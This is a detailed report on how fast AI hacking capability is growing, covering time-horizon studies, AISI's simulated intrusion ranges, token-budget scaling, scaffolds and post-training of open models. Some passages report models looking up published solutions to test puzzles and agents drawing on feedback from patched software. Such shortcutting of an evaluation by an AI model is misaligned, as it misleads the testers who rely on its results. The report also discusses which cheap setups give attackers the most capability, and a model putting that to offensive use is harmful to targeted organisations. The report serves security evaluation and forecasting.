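According to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. At the slowest rate, the price halves about every four months, and at the fastest, almost every month. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an Epoch AI finding that no earlier transformative technology became cheaper this quickly.

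These prices reflect cheaper hardware and competition between sellers as well as better methods. In a separate paper, *Price of Progress*, Gundlach and other colleagues tried to remove both influences by looking only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining gain was a factor of around three per year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Separating these causes matters for forecasting, but someone buying an attack benefits from any fall in price, whatever the cause.

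Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that if demand for compute keeps outgrowing supply, access to the best models will become more expensive and ordinary users will move to smaller models, which will soon match today's frontier. A fixed level of hacking ability could therefore keep getting cheaper even during a shortage.

Some models already run on a single gaming graphics card. In 2025 the best open models of that size were a year or less behind the frontier, according to *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. If the same lag held for cyber skill, a home computer could run a model equal to Mythos Preview by April 2027.

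That date is optimistic for an attacker. The comparison used user ratings and tests of knowledge and reasoning, none of which require a model to keep track of a long intrusion. Small models may be further behind at that. But most attackers would not be limited to a home computer, because they can rent larger machines for a short time.

### Why the drivers are hard to separate

Developers have increased compute, improved their methods and collected better data all at once, so the same results fit several explanations. Suppose the best model each year uses four times as much compute as the previous year's, but improves as if compute had grown twelvefold. The extra factor of three could come from new discoveries or from one old discovery that helps more as models get larger, and researchers can't tell which from the results of leading models.

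The difference matters for forecasts, because if compute stopped growing, progress would continue in one case and stop in the other.

Experiments can change one thing at a time, but the gains overlap, so the gain attributed to each change depends on which others are already in place. The separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the actual combined improvement was 7.9-fold. Patel and Han's separate gains for data and recipes multiply to about 44-fold, but using both gave about 15-fold.

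Gains from reinforcement learning are even harder to attribute to a single cause. The method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, because otherwise there is no success to reinforce. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that it began to work partly because better data had produced models good enough to learn this way. The early reasoning models, trained to think at length before answering, improved some benchmark scores as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. They also cost more to run, because part of the gain came from extra inference compute. Few companies publish how much compute they use for post-training, so outsiders cannot estimate the trend reliably.

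Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can make a follower look more efficient than it is. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A company that distils a frontier model benefits from the leader's compute, and it could not have reached the frontier first by the same method.

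### What this implies for cyber capability

All these estimates concern general ability, measured by text prediction or broad benchmarks. None divides the growth in cyber capability between compute and methods, so any such split is an inference.

A rough estimate of compute's contribution assumes that cyber ability depends on effective compute, as general ability does. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency three- to tenfold, effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold, and training compute accounts for 41% to 59% of its doublings. If cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, each doubling of effective compute would lengthen the horizon by about 37% to 57%. If growth in training compute has slowed as much as the step from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra suggests, and efficiency grows tenfold a year, compute's share is only about a fifth.

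Methods and data probably matter more for cyber skill than these shares suggest. Reinforcement learning suits hacking because a computer can often check whether an attempt worked. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 through post-training, for example, but post-training also uses compute, so this case doesn't cleanly separate the effect of methods and data from that of compute either.

The same rates give a rough check on the lag. About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A Chinese developer that had a seventh of an American leader's compute and increased it fivefold a year would reach the leader's current level in about nine months if efficiency improved threefold a year, and in six months if it improved tenfold. AISI's measured lag of four to seven months fits the faster rate better. But a country's share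 of chips is a poor guide to the size of one company's training run, and distillation could produce the same short lag even if methods improved much more slowly.

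## Timed tasks and simulated networks: how fast frontier capability is growing

Estimates of compute and algorithmic progress describe general ability, so researchers use two kinds of test to measure growth in hacking skill. In the first, a model attempts many separate tasks, each labelled with the time a human expert would need, and researchers estimate how long a task it can complete. In the second, the model tries to carry out a whole intrusion in a simulated company network. Both show very fast growth, but by late 2026 many of the tests had become too easy for the best models, so the most recent growth is the hardest to measure.

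### How a time horizon works

Benchmark scores are hard to compare over time. Going from 40% to 60% may be a large or small improvement, depending on how hard the remaining tasks are. Once models solve nearly every task, researchers must switch to a new benchmark with a different scale. In 2025 METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed using the time a task takes a person as a common scale.

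Researchers first give each task a human time, by timing experts or by asking them for an estimate. They then run a model on all the tasks and record which ones it completes. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so the researchers fit an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *β*)))

Here *β* is the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task, *θ* is the model's ability on the same scale, and *a* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula comes from exam design, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams.

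When *β* equals *θ*, the model has a 50% chance of success, and the task length at that point is its 50% time horizon. If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and *a* is 0.7 for each doubling of task length, the curve gives it an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, 20% on a four-hour task and 6% on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, so a published horizon means little without the success rate it refers to.

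The last step is to plot the horizon of the best model at each date against its release date and fit an exponential curve. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) each year. That factor is 2.8 for a doubling time of eight months and 5.9 for 4.7 months.

AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in AISI's test. The 16 minutes measures the tasks' difficulty, and the model may take much less time or much more. Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for a machine. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

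### Doubling times for hacking and for software

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five benchmarks. The shortest were terminal commands that an expert types in about a second. The longest were "capture-the-flag" puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text. One of these took the fastest team 25 hours. On the curve fitted to seven leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. It was six minutes for the best models of mid-2025.

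At the time, METR had found a horizon of about an hour for software engineering. Peters suspected that part of the tenfold difference came from the human times, because elite teams racing each other finish faster than the professionals METR hired. Hacking may also be harder for models, because one wrong step can ruin an exploit without any sign of what went wrong.

Peters, a software engineer who paid for the tests privately, called the result a rough research note. Each model had one attempt at each task, and most of the human times were estimated with AI help. The models had almost certainly seen some of the puzzles in training. Peters found them searching the web for published solutions several times, and then restricted their access.

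Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than the horizon itself. If every estimate is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time will be wrong if the error depends on task length, which is possible here because Peters had recorded competition times for only 40 tasks, including all those longer than six hours.

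Peters and Jack Payne later planned an extension with professional time estimates, several runs per task and benchmarks built from real vulnerabilities. A 2026 study by Lyptus Research did much of this. According to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, it used Peters's five benchmarks and two based on real flaws, and ten security professionals calibrated the human times. On 291 tasks, the horizon doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 and every 5.7 months from 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to roughly three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both of which were above the trend.

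Horizons from different studies can't be joined into one series. Extending Peters's trend from June 2025 to February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, gives a horizon of about 18 minutes. Lyptus measured one ten times longer. Some of the gap may be real acceleration, but the two studies also used different tasks, human baseline times and limits on how long a model could work.

The five-month and 5.7-month doubling times cover different periods, so their similarity doesn't show that the two studies agree. Peters's five-month figure starts in 2019, and the comparable figure in the Lyptus study is 9.8 months. The oldest models account for much of this discrepancy. A trend that doubles every five months and reaches six minutes in mid-2025 starts at a few hundredths of a second for GPT-2, which is shorter than any task Peters set. Lyptus put GPT-2 at 30 seconds. GPT-2's hacking ability has no practical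 importance, but its position strongly affects a trend line drawn from 2019. Estimates that start in 2024 avoid this problem but rely on fewer models.

AISI's estimates come from a suite of 95 short tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve*. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025, it estimated that both the 50% and the 80% horizon doubled every eight months. Its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months is for the 80% horizon alone. Over two years, a horizon would grow eightfold at the first rate and 34-fold at the second. Leaving out any single model moves the later estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

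Software engineering is a useful comparison because it needs related skills and METR has tested it for longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that time horizons had doubled every 196 days (about 6.4 months) since GPT-2. AISI recalculated METR's results with its own starting date and success rate and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models could by then complete half of tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks.

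| Estimate | Skill | Models covered | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Hacking | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | 5 months | 5.3× |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 2019 to early 2026 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3× |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 2024 to early 2026 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Up to November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8× |
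| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| METR, January 2026 | Mainly software | Since 2019 | 50% | 6.4 months | 3.6× |
| AISI, from METR's results | Mainly software | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2× |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Mainly software | Recent models | 50% | 3.6 months | 10× |

For models since 2024, estimated growth is a little slower in hacking than in software, but a few models or tasks could account for the difference. The November 2026 software figure also covers newer models than any of the hacking estimates. It is reasonable to expect that progress in hacking has sped up too, since AISI regards cyber skill as increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But this is an inference from one skill to another,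 and by the spring of 2026 AISI's short tasks had become too easy to test it.

### When models pass the longest tasks

Only six tasks in AISI's suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap.

These near-perfect scores make time horizons hard to estimate. A time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80% or 50%. If a model still succeeds almost every time at the longest task, the data don't reach that length, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the success curve. AISI therefore could not say how far the two models had exceeded its 4.7-month trend, or whether they had started a faster one.

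AISI keeps the budget cap partly because, without it, the models succeed too often for a time horizon to be calculated. The cap makes the published horizons comparable with each other, but they understate what the models can do with a larger budget.

METR had the same problem, since most tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved almost all of it. Longer tasks are expensive to make. Timing one expert once on a 40-hour task takes a full working week, and a single timing is a poor measure because experts differ. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, so the data are weakest for the task lengths that matter most for new models.

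Older tests of hacking skill also quickly became less useful as models improved. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to restrict it to selected organisations. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about exploiting flaws than about finding them.

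Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index to compare models that had been tested on different benchmarks. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

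Part of the dispute came from a mix-up between two versions of the model. Testers had run some benchmarks on an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Some of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so two models could both score close to the maximum even when one was far better. Newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench, which covers 41 real flaws in a browser component, showed a clear gap.

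Epoch AI had weaker evidence on finding flaws because it knew of no public benchmark that was still hard enough, so it looked at published vulnerabilities instead. In April, the number rated high or critical across 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic's programme for defenders offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were also spending far more on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

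The partners reported mixed results. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview on par with elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, benefited much less. They had reportedly already run several other AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one more low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

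The curl result could mean that Mythos Preview was no better than earlier tools at finding flaws, or that curl had few left to find. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. A model that can write an exploit can also check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves both defenders and attackers a lot of sorting.

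Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'". The case for a jump in exploit development is strong, since the index, AISI's tests and Anthropic's own results agree. But the index depends on hard tests, which don't stay hard for long. Less than three months after the review, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

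AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can keep track of an intrusion from beginning to end. The Last Ones has 32 steps, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Its corporate network has four subnets, or separate sections, and the attack runs from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.

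Both ranges are easier than most real targets of similar size. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. AISI acknowledges that the ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI also places the vulnerabilities so that at least one route leads to the goal.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of The Last Ones and never finished. The early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. It failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office-network part, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, also in three of ten attempts. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six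 of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

A steady rise in reliability can produce a sudden rise in completed intrusions. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of each other, a model with a 96.3% chance of succeeding at each step would finish 30% of the time, and one with a 98.4% chance would finish 60% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can retry a step that fails, but over a long chain, small improvements at each step still have a larger effect on the chance of finishing. Several steadily improving models in a row can therefore fail to complete a range before the completion rate rises rapidly.

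The two versions of Mythos Preview also complicate any trend based on release dates. A later version of the same model can change AISI's estimate of frontier capability without a new product release, as AISI points out. With only ten attempts per version, the difference between three and six successes could easily be chance. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

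The consulting firm Booz Allen also found that few models could finish an intrusion. Of the 18 it tested on a live network, only Claude Mythos finished, although better software around the other models later closed the gap (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*).

### Zero Energy

After the spring results, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy, unlike The Last Ones, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted route to the goal.

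The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that watches each machine for attacks. The model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details for the company's systems. AISI gave it nothing but the goal of gaining administrative control of the research section (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

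GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs when AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release.

The table gives the closed models' results on all three ranges. The last column is a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate, assuming that runs are independent.

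| Model | Release | Range | Completed runs | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, early version | Internal version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | April 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
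| GPT-5.6 Sol | By August 2026 | Zero Energy | None | Number of runs not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Even at the lower bounds of their intervals, the two Astra models succeed on Zero Energy more than half the time. Unlike earlier models, they formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

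The cost fell quickly too. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, 61% less. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These figures cover only running the model on a network that someone else had already built and connected it to. They exclude whatever an attacker would spend on choosing a target and reaching it.

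Some test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. It had also turned off a set of Windows protections that did not work well on simulated machines, and the software lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards. AISI had intended the models to break into the outward-facing machines first, but a configuration error let them reach protected internal services without doing so. This error weakens the claim that the models can break into such a network from outside. It does little to explain the difference between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and failed.

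Other conditions may have made the range harder than a typical company. Zero Energy is small and tidy, with no real users to make mistakes and none of the forgotten old systems that real organisations accumulate. It also lacks the cloud services most organisations rely on, though it is unclear whether this helped or hindered the models. Zorz reports that AISI thinks better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could each improve the results.

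It is still unclear how far the result extends to well-protected targets. AISI said that its findings supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which GPT-6.2 Astra shares with GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can earn that rating by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

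The two findings may be compatible, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy follows many good security practices, but some of its protections were off and nobody was monitoring it. Irregular's tests also suggest that the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was less abrupt than the Zero Energy results imply. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved seven of 11 long attack scenarios. On Irregular's individual network-attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%.

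Evasion, the ability to avoid detection, was the skill that barely improved. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. AISI's ranges hardly test evasion. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and remove intruders. A median run of 15 hours would give such a team time to notice the attack. Defenders may also be using capable models, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that tests of attack alone leave out what those models add to the defence.

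## Experiments that vary compute, scaffold or training

Benchmark trends don't show how much compute, scaffolds and training each contribute, because all three improve together. Some studies change one input and hold the rest fixed, though few do so cleanly. They show large effects from the token budget, the scaffold and post-training, but some models gain much more than others from the same extra compute.

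### More tokens for the same model

Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex 2 million tokens per task and measured a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours. The Decoder reported that the horizon rose to 10.5 hours with 10 million tokens. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, the frontier would take about ten months to improve that much.

The extra tokens probably account for only part of the increase. According to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed, so those tasks got a second attempt as well as a larger budget. If success falls with task length as in the earlier worked example (80% at a quarter of the horizon) and the two attempts are independent, a second attempt with no extra tokens would lengthen the horizon 2.4-fold, to about 7.4 hours. The real effect is smaller, though not zero, because the attempts aren't independent.

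AISI and Irregular used a cleaner design, giving each attempt a very large budget and recording how much of it was used before each success. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes attempts of up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Models from November 2025 benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Older models gained less, and many levelled off quickly. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

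Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points:

*S*(*b*) = *S*₀ + *k* × log₂(*b*/*b*₀)

Here *S*₀ is the success rate at a starting budget *b*₀, and *k* is the gain per doubling. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 percentage points. Another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since a success rate can't pass 100%.

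A single long attempt is still cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and all cost less than $60. Testers face a large bill because they need to run several attempts at each of many tasks, which someone trying to break into one system doesn't need to do.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* repeated the experiment on cyber ranges with seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance again rose with the logarithm of the token budget, and AISI saw no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill for this.

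In the same study, with a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased Opus 4.6's average to about 16 steps. This gain of about six steps is slightly smaller than the gain of about eight between the two models.

Step counts somewhat overstate the models' progress, because the later steps take longer. The best run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that an expert would need only about 6 hours for those 22, out of the 14 it then estimated for the whole range. On the industrial range, the newest models completed an average of fewer than 1.5 of the seven steps.

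### Which models gain most

AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, and expects them to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. Figures in Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* fit this pattern. They come from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 exploit-development tasks, with limits of two and six hours per task that allow for differences in model speed.

| Model | Tasks solved in 2 hours | In 6 hours | Gain |
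|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 39 | 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 216 | 293 | 77 |

Tripling the time raised every model's total by roughly a quarter to a third, so the stronger models gained far more tasks. If GLM-5.2 kept gaining ten tasks per tripling, it would need almost a year per task to match what GLM-5.3 does in two hours. The test conditions may have differed between the three models, but that matters little for the effect of time on each one.

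Training can change how much a model gains from a long run. In its card for *GLM-5.1*, Z.ai says its earlier models, including GLM-5, made quick gains with familiar techniques and then stopped improving, so giving them more time "doesn't help". It says GLM-5.1 overcame this. Z.ai was describing programming and similar work in general, but the older models AISI tested also levelled off on cyber tasks.

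### The same model in a different scaffold

The Chinese technology company Tencent tested Z.ai's models on CyberGym inside its own security-analysis system, which divides the work among several agents. The table compares Tencent's results with those Z.ai published. Z.ai ran at least GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its tests.

| Model | CyberGym score published by Z.ai | Score in Tencent's system |
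|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 43.2% | Not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.7% | 84.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 84.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | Not tested |

Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold added 15 points to GLM-5.1's score. Two rounds of new Z.ai models gained almost exactly as much without Tencent's system. But the score barely changed when Tencent switched to the newer GLM-5.2. A good scaffold may help a weaker model do things that a stronger model can do without it. Scores may also be nearing the test's ceiling, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both score just under 84% on Z.ai's card.

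Tencent had to correct its procedure before publishing the 84.0% result because its agents had been getting feedback from the patched version of the software. A team of agents may well use more tokens than one agent, in which case part of the 15-point difference is due to inference compute.

Anthropic's research on teams of agents has this difficulty too, but reports the token counts. Agents working separately on 15 open-source projects found 21 vulnerabilities with 6.5 million tokens, while a coordinated group found 266 with 27 million, according to CyberScoop. The coordinated group found about three times as many vulnerabilities per token, which extra tokens alone are unlikely to explain, given how quickly returns diminish in AISI's experiments.

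Some researchers go further and credit the scaffold with most of the capability. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet registry, used one workflow with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1. It reproduced widely reported discoveries by frontier models and also found new flaws. The new flaws are better evidence, because anyone who builds a workflow after a discovery knows what kind of flaw to expect. The title's "any model" is too strong, since a small distilled model could not run the workflow.

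*Beyond Fable*, by the security consultancy SRLabs, reports that a small Qwen model running on a laptop produced about as many findings as Opus 4.6 on two applications, "but only with the right scaffolding". SRLabs had not validated all the findings, and a model that raises many false alarms can do well on such a count.

The scaffold may matter less as models improve. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, reports that the firm Winfunc used to give its models detailed instructions for each stage of a code review, but has been removing them because current models do more of that reasoning on their own. Winfunc's software still coordinates the work and checks the results.

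Many published comparisons can't show how much the scaffold matters because they change the model at the same time. The Semgrep and Graphistry tests covered in eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) have this problem. They can help a company choose a product, but a good result for GLM-5.2 might be due to the software around it. Scores also depend on the information given to the model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the same model's CyberGym scores differ fivefold between the setting that reveals the least about the vulnerability and the one that reveals the most.

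### The same base model with more post-training

Z.ai's releases come close to a controlled experiment on post-training, because the company updates a model several times without replacing its base. GLM-5.1 scored 25 points higher than GLM-5 on CyberGym when Z.ai ran both in Claude Code.

Z.ai also produced GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 through post-training alone, which improved the model more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. The model gained seven points on CyberGym, but its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, and it solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks. CyberGym appears to have a ceiling, which could explain some of the difference.

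Z.ai included the cyber tasks on purpose, as Axios reported, although it calls the new cyber skill "emergent", which suggests an accidental by-product of better programming. The company also writes that the skill "developed faster than we expected", so it may have intended some improvement and been surprised by how much it got. Its results don't separate the effect of the cyber tasks from that of the additional post-training, because it increased both. Separating them would take a third model with the extra training and none of the cyber tasks.

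Closed developers specialise their models in the same way. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is GPT-5.6 Sol with further cyber training and is available only to approved defenders.

Users can modify an open-weight model after its release, and an early experiment showed that this might take little compute. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved performance on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% over the baseline, within a budget of eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The puzzles were easy by 2026 standards, so the size of the gain is mainly of historical interest. The experiment still implies that a score measured once, with a fixed budget and the tester's own scaffold, is closer to a minimum than a maximum for weights that other people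 can keep improving.

### Capability as a curve against spending

These results show that giving a model a single level of capability is misleading, because its success varies with spending. Which of two models does better can also depend on how much is spent.

An example with invented figures shows when that happens. An expensive model solves 40% of a set of tasks at $10 per task. A cheap model solves 25% with the same number of tokens but costs a tenth as much, so $10 buys ten times the tokens, or 3.3 doublings. If each doubling adds six percentage points, the cheap model reaches 45%, above the expensive model's 40%. If each doubling adds only three, it reaches 35%, below the expensive model. At the same price ratio, the result depends on how much the cheap model improves with extra tokens.

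XBOW has observed that cheaper models have begun to overtake frontier ones, which is consistent with a rise in that gain per doubling. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) found something similar using ten penetration-testing scenarios and budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens. The scenarios used real flaws that were not public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 overall, and a Qwen model small enough to run on a laptop beat Opus 4.6 on some scenarios. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM-5.1. Lebovic warns that the small Qwen model can't simply replace Opus.

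Using several cheap models can work better than using one repeatedly, since different models fail for different reasons. Dual Use's *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 together covered noticeably more on these scenarios than either alone, although V4 Pro by itself did not advance what open-weight models could do on them.

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) expects that a group's ability to develop exploits and break into networks will soon depend on how many tokens it can process, and no longer on how many hackers it employs. In Heelan's experiments, agents built more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six and Opus 4.5 in four. These results support the prediction for exploit development, where a computer can check each attempt, but the experiments did not cover breaking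 into a network and staying there.

If tokens do become the limit, the cost per success is what matters to an attacker. Irregular calculates this by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. The figure is high with a very small budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the remaining attempts can no longer succeed and extra tokens only prolong them. AISI and Irregular both found this dip on difficult tasks. Past the lowest point, each extra dollar gives poorer value, even if the model's success rate is still rising.

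### When more spending does not help

On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 on slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11. It then stalled and made little further progress with the rest of its 100-million-token budget. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or lost the ability to plan over such a long run. This matters for forecasts because a better scaffold might fix the planning but probably couldn't supply a missing skill.

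On AISI's short tasks, however, GLM-5.2 still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million per task. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar difference between short and long work, with the model doing best on self-contained technical tasks.

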